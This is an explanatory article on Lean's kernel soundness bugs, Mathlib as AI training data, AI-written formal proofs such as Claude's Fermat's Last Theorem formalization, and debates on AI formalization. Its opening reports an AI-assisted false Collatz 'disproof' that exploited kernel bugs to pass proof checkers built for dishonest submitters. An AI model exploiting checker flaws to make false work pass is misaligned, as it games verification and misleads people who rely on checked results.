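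The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Lean accepted the proof because its kernel skipped a check on part of an unusual kind of definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this bug worked even against comparator, the tool that the FRO recommends for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. The proof also exploited an unrelated bug to get past nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, but the proof was tested on an older version. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter example of the Lean bug to the FRO, which had a fix ready an hour later.

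Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against Lean's approach. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, but storing them takes a lot of memory. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

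De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, drew the opposite conclusion. Fooling both kernels required two different bugs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Daniel Selsam, by then at OpenAI, had also used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, though Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs. Independent checking can still fail, however. The FRO fixed three more soundness bugs in September, and nanoda had also accepted a false proof based on one of them.

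The FRO has since tried to make independent checks routine. Lean 4.35, available by mid-October, has a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a whole project with the official kernel. A stricter mode also uses four other kernels. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of these, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the FRO. Claude also proved con-leche consistent, which means it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if the set theory behind the argument is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche go wrong, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, as a further check.

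The bugs almost certainly didn't put any false theorems into Mathlib. Exploiting them took deliberately constructed input, and Mathlib's automated tests look for extra axioms and for code that tampers with Lean's record of what it has proved. Con-leche has also checked all of Mathlib, in about 100 seconds. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page, another independent kernel also accepts the library, taking about 37 minutes.

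## Mathlib as training material for AI, and the AI-written mathematics built on it

Researchers use Mathlib's proofs to train AI provers, and the provers then use its definitions, theorems and tactics in proofs of their own.

### From a proof to training data

Here is a two-step proof that a + b + 0 equals b + a for any real numbers a and b:

```
theorem swap_sum (a b : ℝ) : a + b + 0 = b + a := by
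  rw [add_zero]
  rw [add_comm]
```

The file contains only the tactics. To make training data from it, a program has to run the proof in Lean and record the proof state before each step. The state lists the available assumptions and, after the symbol ⊢, what remains to be proved.

| Proof state | Next tactic | Earlier theorem it uses |
|---|---|---|
| `a b : ℝ ⊢ a + b + 0 = b + a` | `rw [add_zero]` | x + 0 = x |
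| `a b : ℝ ⊢ a + b = b + a` | `rw [add_comm]` | x + y = y + x |

A model trained on the first two columns can learn to predict the next tactic from the state. A second model, trained on the third column, can learn to pick useful theorems out of the library, which has far too many for a prover to try them all at every step.

LeanDojo, a toolkit that Kaiyu Yang and colleagues released in June 2023, extracted data of both kinds from nearly 100,000 theorems in mathlib3. Many theorems in the library have almost the same proof as a nearby theorem, so a model could do well on a random test sample by repeating what it had memorized. The team therefore also tested on theorems whose human proofs used at least one earlier result that no training proof used.

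Volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4 a month later, and Lean 4 could not run the proofs in that dataset. Smaller changes also cause problems. A model that learned the name `if_pos` from older proofs may keep writing it after Lean has dropped it.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin once proposed a shared repository of AI-written proofs, without human review, that could also serve as training data. According to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, they planned to delete every file that stopped compiling when Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, hoping that someone's AI would repair it. thequantummilkman worried that large parts of the library would regularly disappear.

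### How much AlphaProof took from Mathlib

In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover, and a companion system for geometry reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained AlphaProof. Its network first learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of code and mathematics with about 300 billion tokens. It then learned to imitate human-written proofs in Mathlib, using about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from them.

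AlphaProof then trained by reinforcement learning. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, a process called autoformalization, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Even a mistranslated statement is a valid exercise. For instance, the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros would be easy to disprove.

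Mathlib therefore supplied the human proofs that AlphaProof was trained to imitate, but it was not the main source of training data by volume. If anything, comparing the two figures understates how much of the training data was machine-generated, because a pair is a single step and a problem may take many. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on machine-generated variants of each problem. This took two to three days for each of the three Olympiad problems it solved.

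AlphaProof also had Mathlib loaded whenever it practiced. It suggested several tactics for the current state, Lean ran them, and a search program continued from the most promising results. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so the two-step proof above would score −2. Mathlib's `ring` tactic proves the same theorem in one step, and that proof would score −1.

Gaps in Mathlib limited what AlphaProof could do. The team added about 100 elementary theorems and some definitions and tactics, many of which Mathlib has since accepted. Mathlib was still poorly suited to Olympiad geometry, so the team left the geometry problem to the companion system.

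### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Two years later, in September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described how Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. The model was an internal version roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They did better on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University (Peng is also a researcher at Anthropic). Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean compiles them faster. It also describes each theorem in ordinary language so agents can find and reuse each other's work.

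People occasionally suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalization projects.

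The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, over five times as many lines as Mathlib. About 2.5 million of those lines are generated boilerplate, as much code as all of Mathlib. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that it takes about five and a half hours to compile on a machine with 96 processor cores. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself and reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

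The code is too specialized for Mathlib as well as too large. The proof relies on several deep theorems, including ones by Barry Mazur and Ken Ribet, and Claude proved them only in the special cases it needed, not in the general form that Mathlib's contributors prefer. Claude's argument also covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. That is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, because an earlier project had dealt with a class of primes that includes all the smaller odd ones, but it makes the methods less useful for other purposes.

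Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib's maintainers would accept. If they did accept it, they would have about six times as much code to maintain as they do now.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, so for him the formalization added essentially nothing to mathematics, but he was excited about what it showed AI could do. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they may soon check new research as people write it, and find papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. His own project continues. He had promised his funder that he would add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and help people explore a more modern proof, and Claude's code does neither.

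Axiom, an AI company, has since released an even larger body of AI-written Lean that it intends for reuse. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes about 16 million lines of code covering a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. Links connect the code to the matching passages of the text. The Stacks Project gave the AI agents a better plan than the proof of a single theorem would have, because its human editors had spent two decades organizing its definitions and theorems for others to build on. The Lean version also builds on Mathlib and will stay useful only if someone keeps the two compatible.

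Some mathematicians use AI to formalize their own work. Taylor took about ten hours of Lean classes in 2025. In early 2026, he and a colleague used AI to formalize two of their joint papers within a month. When he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, he lets the AI write nearly everything. When he wants to explore the structure of a long proof or a whole field, he guides the definitions and statements. His collaborator David Muñoz-Lahoz has used AI to build a reusable library for their field, Banach lattices, and teaches others to contribute.

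### Tau Ceti and its neighbors

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating a library called Tau Ceti with academic and industry partners. AI writes all of its code, and people decide what it should contain.

Work begins with a roadmap, a plan for formalizing an area of mathematics. People write the roadmaps, sometimes with AI's help, and other people review every change. Current themes include partial differential equations and reductive algebraic groups.

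A contributor then sets an AI agent to work on part of a roadmap and pays for its computing. Contributors can register what they are working on so that other people's agents don't work on it too. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request, which may add at most 3,000 lines. Automated tests compile the code, run Mathlib's linters and check for extra axioms.

Next, AI reviewers judge the pull request against public, human-written rubrics, which cover matters such as correctness, generality, naming and duplication of existing code. Reviewers also use the rubrics to look for statements that are true only because nothing meets their conditions. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is prime, because there are no such numbers. A reviewer can approve the pull request, ask for changes or block it. A person who later notices a problem in the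 code can report it and leave the repair to AI.

This saves human reviewers a lot of time, but the author and the reviewer may be copies of the same model and so miss the same mistakes. The project is developing ways to compare the quality of reviews, using both human and AI judges. It also acknowledges that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. It expects people to gain confidence in them as agents prove more theorems that build on them, since a wrong definition is likely to cause problems eventually.

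Tau Ceti always follows Mathlib's design decisions. Every hour, a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib, and agents repair any code the update breaks. If Mathlib's contributors split up a typeclass, as they did with ordered monoids, the agents have to adapt Tau Ceti's code.

Tau Ceti will not submit its code to Mathlib, where human reviewers already have a long queue. Mathlib's contributors may take material from Tau Ceti, rework it and submit it themselves. Tau Ceti aims only for code that is correct and reusable, and leaves people to find the clearest and most general way to organize the mathematics. Its organizers argue that the project shouldn't discourage anyone from writing a better version for Mathlib. They recognize that students may feel differently, and have promised to delete material if necessary to make room for a student's project.

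Formal Frontier, a project of the Mathlib Initiative, starts from existing texts instead of roadmaps. Its AI agents had turned 41 texts into formal libraries by October 2026, according to *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026). Another AI-maintained library, AINTLIB, covers number theory. It updates to the latest Mathlib every day, but has looser standards than Tau Ceti and allows `sorry` in unfinished work.

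The Lean FRO runs two further AI projects, Hex and Palomar. Hex is a set of programs for computer algebra. People specify what each program should do, and AI writes both the program and the proof that it works. Palomar is a public registry of results that Lean has checked. Each entry shows the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments, to help readers judge whether the theorem means what its author says it does.

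### Whether to formalize everything now

Asher, who builds a search tool for Lean, wants a coordinated effort to formalize all known mathematics. He argues mainly that AI results keep depending on the same unformalized foundations. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture with a short argument that relied on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib didn't have. A formal proof that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines, while the complete version took 1.2 million. Asher would rather have such foundations built once than have every project build its own.

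Asher supports a proposal by the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. Asher reports Lichtman's estimate that all known mathematics would take around 10 billion lines of Lean. At the speed of the Fermat run, one team of agents would need about 23 years to write that much, and eight teams would need about three. Compiling it could be harder, and at the Fermat code's rate would take a 96-core machine almost six months. Asher agrees that Lean is not ready for this and calls for ways to spread the work over many machines.

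Kunal Marwaha, one of Prove2Me's creators, also wants to use AI to formalize mathematics on a large scale. *Review of «Towards a world mathematical commons»* describes his plan for a broad coalition of mathematicians to direct the work (Alonso, 2026).

Avigad and colleagues, speaking only for themselves, sympathize with the goal but fear that a rush would do lasting damage. They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics. They think a bad formalization is worse than none, partly because it could discourage people from formalizing the theorem properly.

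Their main example is from February 2026, when Math, Inc., an AI company, formalized results on sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to clean up the company's code, found that it wasn't worth the effort, and started again with AI's help. They also doubt that Claude's Fermat code has much lasting value. Buzzard is one of the seven authors, although Anthropic had quoted him as saying that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon". The two views are compatible if he meant that Claude could build each layer of its proof on the last, but the code has yet to prove useful to anyone else.

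They are more positive about formal proofs of new results. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version removed most doubt that the solution was correct. However, the formal and informal versions of some of OpenAI's other results didn't match, so a reader could not rely on one to explain the other.

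Alonso lists ten conditions that the seven authors set for good formalization. A new library should rely on libraries that people manage, Mathlib above all, and avoid duplicating them. It should prove theorems in general form, link them to the existing literature, and stay compatible with each version of Lean and Mathlib. Its code should be open and its reviews public. The authors also warn against accepting bad code with a plan to fix it later. They still think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, and they want a nonprofit platform where mathematicians control the tools.

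Asher wants much of this too. He calls for one public library, independent of any company, that defines each concept once. The two sides differ more on how much harm a fast, messy start would do, which depends on whether AI can clean up its own code. The sphere-packing case suggests that it couldn't in February. But Taylor found that the quality of AI-written Lean improved dramatically over the next nine months, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof isn't necessarily more general, so this doesn't settle the matter, but a messy start now looks less harmful than it did at the beginning of the year.

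Other experts oppose large-scale AI formalization altogether, including some of the seven authors' closest friends and colleagues. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it, and that the result records that understanding. If he is right, mathematicians could lose something by leaving formalization to AI, because code that an AI writes and nobody reads can be correct without recording anyone's understanding.

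Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October favored using formal proof alongside existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends that mathematicians preserve opportunities for people to contribute without AI.
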